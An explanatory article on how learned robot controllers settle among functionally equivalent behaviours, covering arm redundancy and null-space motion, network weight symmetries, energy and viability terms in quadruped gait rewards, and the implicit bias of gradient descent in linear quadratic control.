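# How learned robot controllers select among functionally equivalent behaviours

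## What it means for robot behaviours to be equivalent

A robot with two arms can pick up a cup with its left or right hand, by the handle or the opposite side, and with its elbow pointing down or outward. If the task is to get the cup off the table, all of these behaviours count as success. The robot still has to choose one, often without being told which.

A robot that learns chooses its behaviour using a policy, a function that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles) to what it does next. The policy is nearly always a neural network, which engineers train by adjusting its weights, the numbers that scale the signals between its units, until the robot does well at the task. Two behaviours are task-equivalent when they score the same on the stated task, even if they differ in other ways. Which task-equivalent behaviour a trained policy ends up with can depend on things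 its designers never thought of as decisions, such as the random numbers used at the start of training or the pose the robot happens to be standing in.

### Bernstein's problem

Before there were learning robots, the Russian neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein recognised the same problem in human movement. The body has far more joints and muscles than most movements need, so different movements can achieve the same goal. Movement scientists call this the degrees-of-freedom problem. A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move, such as the rotation of a single joint.

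Bernstein's best-known observation is that the path of a blacksmith's hammer varies less from blow to blow than the smith's body postures do. In *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance*, Martin, Reimann and Schöner (2019) point out flaws in the original report. Bernstein aligned the repetitions by how they ended instead of by the starting posture, and he directly compared variation in the hammer's position with variation in body configuration, which is a different kind of quantity. The underlying idea still holds under better methods. When researchers measure all the variation in joint angles, repetitions of a movement differ more in the directions that leave the hand where it is than in the directions that move it.

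The same paper questions whether the nervous system has to choose among solutions at all. A neural network could have a structure that yields just one of the many solutions, and then only scientists would have the problem of working out which one. The three researchers are inclined to reject this for people, because people change their solution with the conditions. The doubt is stronger for robots, because a trained policy need not contain anything that compares left hand with right. It computes an action, and the way it was trained may entirely explain why it computes that one.

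### Joints, trajectories, strategies, weights

Redundancy means having more freedom than the task requires, and it occurs at several levels. Levac, Huber and Sternad (2019), in *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality*, illustrate these nested levels with Bernstein's example of a hammer striking an anvil. A human arm without the hand has seven degrees of freedom and a point in space has three coordinates, so many joint configurations put the hammer head in the same place. The hammer head can also travel to the anvil along many paths. Finally, the anvil has an extended surface, and a blow anywhere along it will do.

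Robots have the same freedom of joints and freedom of trajectories. At a higher level, they also have a choice of strategy, where the alternatives differ in kind, such as using the left hand or the right, or passing an obstacle on one side or the other. Each such alternative is a behaviour mode. A learned controller adds the level of network weights, since networks with different weights can produce identical motion at every joint.

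The levels can vary separately. *Different spatio-temporal strategies for controlling a striking gesture to slide an object* studied people striking an object to slide it a set distance, and identified three ways of shaping the fingertip's path that appeared regardless of which joints a participant preferred to use. On a robot with several arms, the levels also constrain one another. *Embodying Multi-Hand Manipulation Policies by Searching the Assignment and Null Spaces* (2026) therefore searches over which arm performs which motion together with each arm's posture, because a sensible assignment won't work if the elbows collide.

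### The spare joint, worked through

At the level of joints the freedom has an exact description. Over a short instant, the hand's velocity depends linearly on the joint velocities:

task velocity = J · (joint velocity)

J, the Jacobian, is a table of numbers with one row for each task quantity and one column for each joint. A column gives the hand's velocity when that joint alone turns at unit speed. If there are more joints than task quantities, many joint velocities give the same hand velocity, and all of them have the form

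joint velocity = J⁺ · (task velocity) + (I − J⁺J) · z

*Manipulator Differential Kinematics* (Haviland and Corke, 2022) calls the first term end-effector motion (the end effector is the hand or tool) and the second null-space motion. The matrix J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, turns a desired hand velocity into one of the joint velocities that produce it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The vector z can be any joint velocity, and the factor I − J⁺J removes every component of it that would move the hand. The remainder lies in the null space, the set of directions in which the joints can move without changing the task outcome.

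Take an arm that lies flat on a table and has three links, each one unit long, with relative joint angles of 0°, 90° and 0°. The link nearest the base points along the x-axis, and the other two stand in line at right angles to it, so the hand is at (1, 2). The task is to control the hand's two coordinates. With three joints and two coordinates there is one spare dimension, and the Jacobian is

```
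J = | -2  -2  -1 |
    |  1   0   0 |
```

The last column, for instance, shows that turning the joint nearest the hand at one radian per second moves the hand at (−1, 0), one unit per second to the left. Multiplying J by the null direction, (0, 1, −2), gives zero. The middle joint moves the end of its link to the left while the last joint turns the opposite way twice as fast, and the two effects cancel at the hand.

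Suppose now that the hand should move at (−1, 0). At least three simple joint velocities will do it.

| Joint velocity | Resulting hand velocity | Size of the joint velocity | Multiple of (0, 1, −2) in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4, 0.2) | (−1, 0) | 0.45 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.4 |

The joint velocity (0, 0.4, 0.2) is what J⁺ alone produces. It stands at right angles to the null direction, so adding any amount of null-space motion can only make it longer, and it is the smallest solution there is. *A Purely-Reactive Manipulability-Maximising Motion Controller* (2020) describes the pseudoinverse as the most common choice for redundant robots. (The preference for the smallest sufficient change also appears when gradient descent fits a network's weights, where no engineer put it in.)

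All this holds only for an instant, because J changes as the arm moves. *Approximating High Dimensional Self-Motion Manifolds via Deep Generative Models* (Gao, Song and Wu, 2026) describes the whole set of postures for the same three-link arm. When the hand is between one and three units from the base, as it is here at about 2.24, the postures that hold it in place form a single closed curve, and the arm can slide from any of them to any other without moving the hand. When the hand is closer than one unit, the curve splits in two, and the arm cannot get from one curve to the other without moving the hand. So even one spare joint can give the arm both a continuous range of options and an either-or choice.

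Gao and colleagues also stress that redundancy depends on both the robot and the task. A seven-joint arm has one spare dimension if the task fixes the hand's position and orientation, and four if it fixes only the position, so more behaviours are equivalent when the task specifies less.

An engineer can use z to express a preference. Haviland and Corke set z to the gradient of a performance measure, so that the arm improves its posture while the hand continues its task. During teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, *FACTR* (2025) uses a null-space term to hold an arm near a resting posture that the user chooses. Without some such term, gravity tends to pull a redundant arm into awkward configurations.

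Human arms also move in ways that a smallest-solution rule would not produce. In *Redundancy, Self-Motion, and Motor Control*, Martin, Scholz and Schöner (2009) had three volunteers move a pointer across a horizontal plane using four joints, two more than the task needs. A substantial part of the joint velocity did not move the pointer. In their model, this motion arises from the softness of muscles and from muscles that span more than one joint. The sample was small, but the pattern recurred across the volunteers.

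A learned policy does not usually contain the formula. If it outputs joint commands, its weights determine some null-space motion at every instant, even if no one has examined it. If it outputs only a position and orientation for the hand, a lower-level controller has to position the spare joint. *CRISP* (2025) provides controllers that include a null-space term for this purpose. Designers can therefore use the choice of action space to set whether the policy or the controller determines the null-space motion.

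### One function, many sets of weights

The weights also have null directions. Most of the relevant theory concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies its input by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. With input weight 2 and output weight 3, the unit computes 3 · max(0, 2x) from an input x. With input weight 6 and output weight 1, it computes max(0, 6x). Both equal 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. In general, multiplying the input weight by any positive number and dividing the output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, as *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) sets out.

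*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden unit in an ordinary ReLU network can be rescaled in this way independently. A network with a thousand hidden units therefore has a thousand directions in which its weights can change without affecting its output. Exchanging two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of just ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats rescaling and exchange as the two main families of symmetry in these networks.

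A rescaled policy is equivalent to the original in the strictest sense, because it moves the robot in exactly the same way in every situation, tested or not. Two separately trained policies are rarely equivalent in this sense. They usually compute different functions that earn the same score, with no guarantee that they agree on anything else.

Even exact equality ends if training resumes. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. Suppose the single unit receives an input of 1 and training takes one small gradient step that should lower the output. Weights of (2, 3) become, say, (1.97, 2.98), and the slope falls from 6 to about 5.87. The same step from (6, 1) leads to (5.99, 0.94), and the slope falls to about 5.63. The slope falls nearly three times as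 much in the second case, although both units started as the same function.

### Two ways of training a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a number called the reward after each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to increase the reward. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, gives the aim as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If the reward is 1 at the moment the cup leaves the table and 0 at all other times, lifting with the left hand and lifting with the right score the same, provided they are equally quick. If γ is 0.99 and the left hand lifts the cup at step 50 but the right hand lifts it at step 60, the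 discounted reward is 0.605 for the left and 0.547 for the right, so the discount favours the left hand even though nobody intended a preference between hands.

Behaviour cloning needs no reward. People demonstrate the task, and supervised learning trains the network to reproduce the demonstrated action for each observation. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) states that this objective is a surrogate, because training minimises the mismatch with the demonstrator's actions rather than the robot's failure rate. This changes which behaviours count as equivalent. If every demonstrator used the right hand, a policy that lifts the cup flawlessly with the left has a large error on the demonstrations, so training pushes it away from that behaviour, even though it would earn the full reward described above.

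### Equivalent on which test?

The three sets of joint velocities in the table are equivalent if we compare only how they move the hand. But if the joint nearest the hand jams, (0, 0.5, 0) still moves the hand at full speed, (0, 0.4, 0.2) moves it at four fifths of that speed, and (0, 0, 1) does not move it at all. Equivalence therefore depends on the test, and most robot evaluations use a coarse test of whether the robot finished the task.

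In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) ran several policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks and recorded collisions, path length and smoothness as well as success. On a box-packing task, the large pretrained policy π0.5 succeeded in 54% of trials and ACT, a policy trained on that task alone, in 48%. The margin of error was 14 points either way, so the trials could not show which succeeded more often. But their motions differed clearly. The path of the hands averaged 4.6 metres for π0.5 and 1.7 metres for ACT, and π0.5 had four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, a measure of roughness). These averages include failed attempts, which makes the comparison less clear, but longer trials do not explain π0.5's longer path, since its trials were slightly shorter on average. Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104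 comparisons on the other measures.

Safety can differ as sharply between policies with similar success rates. On a block-stacking task in the same benchmark, the GR00T N1.6 policy succeeded 4% of the time and Diffusion Policy 6%. The robot's own links struck each other 23.6 times per trial under GR00T and 2.0 times under Diffusion Policy. Because both policies failed in nearly every trial, these collision figures mostly describe how the robot behaved when it failed.

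*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids this difficulty by looking only at successful trials. In a microphone handover task, successful policies still differed in how direct and steady their movements were. The evidence on wear is weaker. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater manipulation, shows that a robot in a water current can still complete its task, but its motors have to produce more force, which the completion rate does not reflect. Motor force is only a proxy for wear, and this result compares conditions rather than two tied policies.

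Policies that perform equally well under some conditions can also perform differently when conditions change. In the microphone task, one policy was efficient while the movement stayed on course but appeared to recover poorly once it strayed. This pattern is plausible with behaviour cloning because, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains, an early error can take the robot into states that the demonstrator rarely visited, where another error is more likely. People showed a similar pattern in the sliding experiment, where the three strategies achieved comparable average performance but only one performed steadily as the demands of the task changed.

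## How secondary reward terms decide the gait of a legged robot

A four-legged robot that has to move forward at one metre per second can trot, swinging diagonally opposite legs together, or bound, moving the front pair of legs and then the hind pair. If the reward measures only speed, both gaits score the same. Designers usually add smaller terms, mostly penalties for things like energy use or jerky motion, which rank the gaits that the main term scores equally.

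The simplest reward of this kind is

reward = (speed tracking) − w · (power)

Speed tracking is highest when the robot moves at the commanded speed. Power is the rate at which the motors do work, found by multiplying each joint's torque (turning force) by its speed of rotation and adding up the results for all the joints. The weight w sets how much each watt reduces the reward.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two gaits match the commanded speed equally well. A robot that stands still receives a small reward for speed tracking and uses a little power to keep its balance.

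| Behaviour | Speed tracking | Power | Score with w = 0.001 | Score with w = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 1.0 | 200 W | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Gait B | 1.0 | 260 W | 0.74 | −0.56 |
| Standing still | 0.1 | 20 W | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Gait A has the highest reward at the smaller weight, and standing still has the highest at the larger weight because it uses the least power. Gait A scores higher than gait B in both columns, and would at any positive weight, because the only difference between them is that gait A uses 60 W less. The weight does affect whether walking scores higher than standing still. Gait A gets 0.9 more than standing still for speed but uses 180 W more, so it scores higher as long as w is below 0.005. If w is zero, both gaits get the same reward, and other parts of training determine which one the robot learns.

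### Different speeds, different gaits

The best-known demonstration is now history. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained policies for the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot with 12 motors. They programmed no gait. The policy output a target angle for each joint, and the reward was essentially

reward = −20 · |v − v*| − 0.04 · power + 20 · v*

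where v is the forward speed and v* the target speed. The last term is a bonus for each time step in which the robot has not fallen. (The full reward also penalises sideways drift and turning.) They trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, with the same weights throughout.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre in simulation | Average speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
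| 0.375 m/s | Walk: the feet land one at a time | 30.7 | 0.396 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot: diagonal pairs land together | 41.2 | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce: all four feet land at about the same time | 90.7 | 1.714 m/s |

Without further training, the real robot's feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation. A conventional controller with hand-coded versions of the three gaits used 87.0, 77.2 and 93.9 units of energy per metre. The learned walk used far less energy than the hand-coded walk, and the learned bounce used only slightly less than the hand-coded bounce.

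The energy term shaped the gait even though it was small compared with the penalty for missing the target speed. A robot that stood still when it should have moved at 0.9 m/s would lose 18 points per time step. If the reported energies are in joules, trotting at that speed took about 40 W and incurred an energy penalty of 1.6 points. Yet when Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the policies made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, which could burn out real motors.

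A fixed weight usually suits only a narrow range of speeds, because power varies with speed. Suppose that gait A in the invented example needs 700 W when the robot goes three times as fast. With a weight of 0.002, the slow version scores 0.60 and the fast version −0.40. Standing still scores 0.06, so a robot trained with this reward would walk at the slow commanded speed but stand still at the fast one. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove this drawback.

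Liang and colleagues therefore made the penalty depend on energy per distance:

energy reward = exp(−power / (1000 · speed + 500 · turning rate))

The result lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the robot spends more energy per metre or per turn. A single policy, trained for all speeds, ran on a real Unitree Go1. As the commanded speed rose, the robot went from a four-beat walk to a walk on diagonal pairs at about 0.4 m/s, to a trot at about 1.1 m/s, and at about 1.7 m/s to a trot in which all four feet leave the ground between steps.

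With the energy weight at zero, the simulated robot bounced at every speed. A weight of 1.0 worked in all the experiments, but with a weight of 1.5 the robot stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s. Averaging energy use over distance makes one weight usable across many speeds, though the robot can still earn the highest reward by standing still.

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison than the earlier work, but a less clear picture of how the gait changes. It used almost exactly the reward at the start of this section on the Unitree Go2, with 12 policies trained with the energy term and 12 without, varying the random seed each time. Adding the term changed the learned gait from a bound to a trot and reduced the cost of transport (energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled) from 1.18 to 0.28 on flat ground in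 simulation. On the real robot it fell from 1.49 to 0.73, although those measurements are noisier.

The term that the designers added to save energy changed the gait from bounding to trotting, which also made the robot more tolerant of delay. On a real course with steps of 10 and 20 centimetres and a downward ramp, the bounding policy failed all five attempts and the trotting policy succeeded in four. Kordos and colleagues attribute the difference to the time the bounding robot spends in the air, about a quarter of the total, which leaves little margin for timing errors. In simulation, a control delay of 20 milliseconds raised the bounding policy's speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, and the trotting policy's only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

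The energy term did not act purely as a tie-breaker. In simulation, the trotting policies mastered somewhat easier terrain than the bounding ones, and increasing the term's weight steadily reduced both energy use and the difficulty of the terrain the policies could master. The robot also trotted at every speed and never used a slow walk. Kordos and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is that they did not divide power by distance. That may not be the whole explanation, since Fu and colleagues did not divide by distance either, although they trained each speed separately.

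### What the designer still has to choose

A designer who wants a robot to minimise energy must first decide what counts as energy. A motor does positive work when it drives a joint and negative work when it brakes one. In the formula used by Fu and colleagues, negative work offsets positive work. Liang and colleagues penalise both, reasoning that braking does not recharge the motor. For a humanoid robot, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) adds a penalty on positive work alone, because penalising negative work would discourage the robot from absorbing energy to steady each step.

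Which gait counts as using less energy can depend on which of these definitions is used. In another invented case, gait C drives at 100 W for half of each stride and brakes at 60 W for the other half, while gait D drives at 70 W and brakes at 10 W.

| Definition of average power | Gait C | Gait D | Cheaper gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking offsets driving | 20 W | 30 W | C |
| Both count as a cost | 80 W | 40 W | D |
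| Only driving counts | 50 W | 35 W | D |

An energy term is also not enough by itself to produce a good gait. When Fu and colleagues trained with one on flat ground, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. They needed slightly uneven ground to get the gaits described above. Liang and colleagues found that an energy term alone did not produce proper behaviour on the Go1, and added penalties for collisions, out-of-range joints and rapid joint commands.

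Kordos and colleagues kept such requirements out of the reward and imposed them as limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities. When they removed the limits but kept the energy penalty, the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, broke its most-violated limit in 53% of time steps, and had a cost of transport of 1.53, worse than with no energy term. Rules about the gait could also override the energy penalty. When the researchers prescribed how long feet should stay in the air and how many should touch the ground at once, the robot kept bounding despite the penalty on power.

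Many rewards contain far more terms than these. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) lists separate penalties for torque, joint acceleration, changes in action, body height, body tilt, collisions and the time feet spend in the air, and adds symmetry penalties for particular gaits. Someone had to set the coefficient for each term, and the values run from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 30 for height. These values cannot be compared directly because the quantities have different units.

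Increasing a reward weight can also make performance worse. In a sweep of reward weights for a four-legged robot, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports that stronger stability penalties improved speed tracking up to a weight of 10 but ruined it at 12. Raising the weight on speed tracking itself increased the total reward but made the tracking worse. A designer who looks only at the total reward may therefore think the policy has improved when it hasn't.

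### Do robots change gait to save energy or to avoid falling?

Robots that minimise energy end up with gaits like those of horses and sheep. Horses, however, switch from a trot to a gallop at a speed where galloping uses more energy than trotting, which is evidence against the long-standing idea in biology that animals change gait to save energy. A competing explanation is that the switch reduces peak forces on the horse's muscles and bones.

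Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, propose viability as another criterion. A state is viable if the robot can still avoid a fall from there. On flat ground, they trained separate walking and trotting policies in simulation and compared them across speeds. Changing from walk to trot at the right speed saved energy, made the strides more regular and let the robot withstand harder sideways pushes. The flat-ground results therefore do not establish whether energy or viability is the criterion that matters.

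Researchers trained a simulated robot to cross eight gaps in a row, separated by platforms only 14 centimetres long. It learned to trot up to the first gap and then switch to a pronk, in which all four legs push off together. The study's preprint, *DeepTransition* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2023), reports that the energy cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 after the switch. Peak forces also rose, so neither saving energy nor sparing the joints can explain the change of gait.

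The preprint also tests the reward weights directly, with 27 policies, one for each combination of high, medium and low weights for viability, energy and peak force. The best policy had a high weight for viability and low weights for the other two, and it crossed every gap in 2,400 attempts. Fourteen policies, including all nine with a high energy weight, stood still, as in the invented example.

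The result at the gaps is weaker evidence against the energy account than it first seems. An energy penalty ranks behaviours that do the task equally well, but at a gap the trot does worse than the pronk. When the researchers forced the robot to trot throughout, it succeeded only 13% of the time. The main task already favoured the pronk, so a small difference in energy had little effect on the choice of gait.

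There is also reason to be cautious about viability as a universal explanation. The researchers acknowledge that viability is hard to quantify, and they measure it by regularity and stability on flat ground but by avoiding falls at gaps. Because the measure changes with the terrain, the explanation is easier to confirm than it would be under a single definition.

### A test of minimal energy in monkeys

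In the robot studies, designers put an energy penalty into the reward, so it isn't surprising that the results reflect it. A stricter test is whether minimal energy predicts which of several equivalent options a system uses when nobody specified a penalty. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test on the brain activity of three rhesus monkeys. The study is old, but its design suits this question unusually well.

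The monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded neural activity into movement. The experimenters recorded about 90 neural units (single neurons or small groups) in the motor cortex and summarised their joint activity in ten dimensions. Two of these controlled the cursor's velocity, and the other eight formed a null space that had no effect on it, like the spare joint motion of a robot arm. Because the experimenters had designed the interface, they knew exactly which activity patterns produced the same velocity.

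In each session the monkeys used two mappings from activity to cursor movement. Hennig and colleagues used data from the first mapping to predict the distribution of null-space activity under the second. They scored each prediction from 0% error for a perfect match to 100% for a complete mismatch.

| Prediction about activity in the null space | Average error |
|---|---|
| The pattern with the fewest spikes (neural firings) | 73.2% |
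| Any physically possible pattern, all equally likely | 56.6% |
| The pattern closest to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| The same overall mix as before, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
| The earlier pattern for that direction, corrected only where the cursor needs it | 17.4% |
| The same mix that previously accompanied this activity in the two cursor dimensions | 13.4% |

With the amount of data available, no prediction could be expected to do much better than 6.7%. The last prediction in the table was the best in 41 of 42 sessions. The minimal-energy idea failed even when the researchers picked the baseline that made its predictions most accurate.

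They then looked at dimensions that had controlled the cursor under the first mapping but not the second. If the brain avoided unnecessary firing, variation in those dimensions should have fallen sharply, but it decreased only slightly.

Spiking is only a proxy for energy use, and the monkeys learned each second mapping within one session, which gave them little time to learn to save energy. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that energy shapes behaviour over longer periods, but it shows that a system can solve a task well while using its redundancy in a way that no simple objective predicts. The best predictor of the monkeys' null-space activity was how their neurons had varied together before. A robot policy may likewise keep motions from earlier training that no term in its current reward favours.

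### Predicting a robot's gait from its reward

If a robot can do its main task equally well with several gaits, changing the secondary reward terms should change which gait it uses. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) come close to testing this directly in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*. They first trained one policy to perform 11 gaits on demand, using a timing signal for each leg to impose the order of footfalls. They then froze that policy and trained a second, smaller one to choose among the gaits according to a single criterion.

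On the flatter parts of a simulated obstacle course, the gait depended on which quantity the policy minimised. The policy that minimised power walked, the one that minimised body rotation trotted, and the one that minimised joint acceleration ambled, which is also a four-beat gait like walking. Each policy did better than the other two on the quantity it minimised. At gaps and large steps, where fewer gaits were workable, the policies switched to bounding gaits.

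The prediction works less well when a policy has to discover its gaits and choose among them at the same time. Bellegarda and Ijspeert report that training then typically settles on a single gait. They also trained a policy with the same reward but no imposed footfall order, and it performed worse than the best imposed gait in most conditions. Fu and colleagues had the same problem in 2021 when they tried to train one policy for all speeds. It learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speed even though bouncing used less energy. They avoided this by first training the policy to copy the three single-speed policies.

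Most learned controllers for four-legged robots trot on fairly flat ground. In Bellegarda and Ijspeert's tests across different terrains and speeds, the trot was the most energy-efficient of 11 gaits in only about a quarter of cases, but it kept the body steadiest in more than half. Many rewards penalise body rotation as well as energy use, so the rotation term may account for some of the trotting that people attribute to saving energy. However, all 11 gaits came from a policy whose training reward penalised both power and body rotation, so the ranking is not neutral.

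In the invented example, a policy can end up with a gait other than the one that scores highest. With a weight of 0.001, gait A scores 0.80 and gait B scores 0.74. Suppose training finds gait B first, and every gait between the two makes the robot stumble, so that it earns only 0.5 for speed. The score would have to fall from 0.74 to below 0.5 before it could rise to 0.80, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps will tend to stay with gait B.

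## How gradient descent picks one controller among many that fit

In the last example, training stayed with gait B because every gait between it and gait A was worse. The path of training can also decide the outcome when there is no such barrier and all the solutions score the same. Gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. If many settings of the weights bring the error to zero, the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights.

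Suppose a policy has two weights, a and b, and computes its action as a times one sensor reading plus b times another. In its only training example the readings are 2 and 1, and the correct action is 1. The error is

error = ½(2a + b − 1)²

Every pair of weights with 2a + b = 1 fits perfectly. (The speeds of the last two joints of the three-link arm had to satisfy the same equation.) One step of gradient descent is

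(a, b) ← (a, b) − η · (2a + b − 1) · (2, 1)

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, training from (0, 0) moves to (0.2, 0.1), then to (0.3, 0.15), and approaches (0.4, 0.2). Training from (0, −1) moves to (0.4, −0.8), then to (0.6, −0.7), and approaches (0.8, −0.6).

Every step is a multiple of (2, 1), so training never moves the weights in the perpendicular direction, (1, −2). The quantity a − 2b measures position along that direction, and it stays at 0 in the first run and at 2 in the second. Both policies fit the training example perfectly, but they act differently on other readings.

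| Starting weights | Final weights | Action for readings (2, 1) | Action for readings (1, 0) | Action for readings (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |

This is an implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than its objective. Here gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is also the solution with the smallest weights, even though the error formula has no term for weight size.

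### A controller that produces its own data

The training example above stays the same whatever the policy does, but when a robot learns by trial and error, its actions help determine which states it experiences next. Researchers often study this in the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a control problem simple enough for exact results.

The state x is a list of numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as how far each joint is from its target angle and how fast it is turning. The next state is

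next state = A · x + B · u

The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes the effect of the control u. A linear controller sets u = K · x, so training has to find the matrix K. The cost of a run is the sum over all time steps, up to a horizon H, of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The first term penalises distance from the target state, which is zero, and the second penalises control effort, like an energy term in a gait reward. The matrices Q and R set the size of each penalty.

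Usually the cost includes a penalty on effort and the training runs start from enough different states to cover every direction. Exactly one controller is then best. To study ties, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, changed both conditions. They set R to zero and trained from starting states that leave some directions out. They also assumed that the controls can push the state in any direction, and they started training from K = 0. In this setting a controller achieves the lowest possible training cost exactly when

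(A + BK) · x₀ = 0 for every training start x₀

which means that it brings each of those states to the target in one step. The condition does not restrict how the controller responds to states at right angles to the training starts, so infinitely many controllers tie.

Their training method was policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises reward (here, the direction that lowers cost).

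### One training start, two systems

A state with two components is enough to show how gradient descent chooses among controllers that fit equally well. In this example, the only initial state used in training is (1, 0), and B is the identity matrix, so the control is added directly to the state.

In the first system, A is also the identity, so the state stays where it is without control. Every training run therefore remains on the first axis and contains no information about how to respond to (0, 1), so that response keeps its initial value of zero. If the robot later starts from (0, 1), the trained controller does nothing and the state stays there. If the initial response to (0, 1) had been a push of (0, 0.5), training would have left that unchanged too, and the state would grow by half at every step, even though the controller would still perform perfectly in training.

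In the second system, A swaps the state's two components, so without control the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a horizon of two steps, the response to (1, 0) at the start affects both later states, while the response to (0, 1) one step later affects only the last, so the gradient for the first response is twice as large. With a learning rate of ¼, a single update fully corrects the first response and half corrects the second. The controller now takes (1, 0) to zero in one step, so the state no longer visits (0, 1), and training ends with the second response still half corrected.

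The step size affects where gradient descent ends up here, although it didn't in the two-weight example. If the steps are very small, the state that reaches the second axis shrinks as the first response gradually improves. This leaves the second response with less to learn from, so it gets only about a quarter of its correction.

| System and step size | Next state from (1, 0), used in training | Next state from (0, 1), not used in training |
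|---|---|---|
| State stays in place, any suitable step size | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Components swap, one large step | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Components swap, very small steps | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0) |

### The general result

Razin and colleagues prove the general form of what happens in the first system. Let K⁽ᵗ⁾ be the controller at iteration t of training. Then

K⁽ᵗ⁾ · x = 0 for every x at right angles to all the states visited in training

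The proof uses the fact that each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of visited states. An update therefore cannot change the controller's response to directions orthogonal to every visited state. Because the controller starts at zero, its response to those directions stays zero.

They also analyse a larger version of the second system, in which the state moves through D axes in turn and training starts from the first. As a baseline they use the controller that is perfect on the training start and applies no control in the other directions. Provided that H is a multiple of D and the learning rate has a particular value, the trained controller's error on unseen directions, divided by the baseline's error, is at most

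4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

With five axes, this is 0.64 for a horizon of 5 steps and about 0.02 for a horizon of 50. In longer runs, the controller visits the later axes more often before it learns to stop at the first, so training corrects more of its responses there.

The result also shows that a familiar rule from supervised learning does not carry over to control. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Here, the smallest controller that fits is the baseline, which has learned nothing about unseen directions. Policy gradient finds a larger controller that performs better, because it trains on states that the system reaches. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

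The researchers also considered systems with random A, because most systems are less static than the first example and less orderly than the second. They prove that one update improves these systems' response to unseen directions on average, but the guaranteed improvement is tiny. For a state with five components and a horizon of five, it is an average reduction in error of about one part in 65 billion, even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. The evidence for the size of the effect comes from experiments.

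In those experiments, with five components, a horizon of five and 20 runs per system, the median training cost was within 0.00000001 of the minimum, so the controllers fit the training task almost equally well. Training did not improve control in unseen directions for the identity system, but it did so substantially for the shifting and random systems, though control there remained imperfect. Extending the horizon to eight steps helped further, but the researchers could not consistently train controllers with much longer horizons.

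A penalty on control effort removes the tie in only some systems. In the swapping system with an infinite horizon and equal penalties on state and effort, the best controller cancels about 62% of the state at each step. The remaining 38% moves to the other axis, so the best behaviour passes through both directions and only one controller produces it. In the identity system, the same penalty leaves the state on the first axis, and infinitely many controllers still tie. A designer therefore can't assume that an effort penalty determines the robot's response to every state.

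### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues then tried neural-network controllers on two simulated nonlinear systems. For the first, they trained a controller to balance a pendulum upright from only two starting positions, about 29 degrees to either side of upright. They tested it from five lower positions, including hanging straight down. The controller brought the pendulum to within about three degrees of upright every time.

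The researchers also trained a comparison controller to perform well from the same two starts but leave the pendulum hanging from the other five, and it did both. This shows that a controller can fit the training starts and fail elsewhere, yet ordinary training produced one that worked. Their explanation is that an untrained network applies almost no force, so the pendulum falls during the first training runs and passes through the lower positions.

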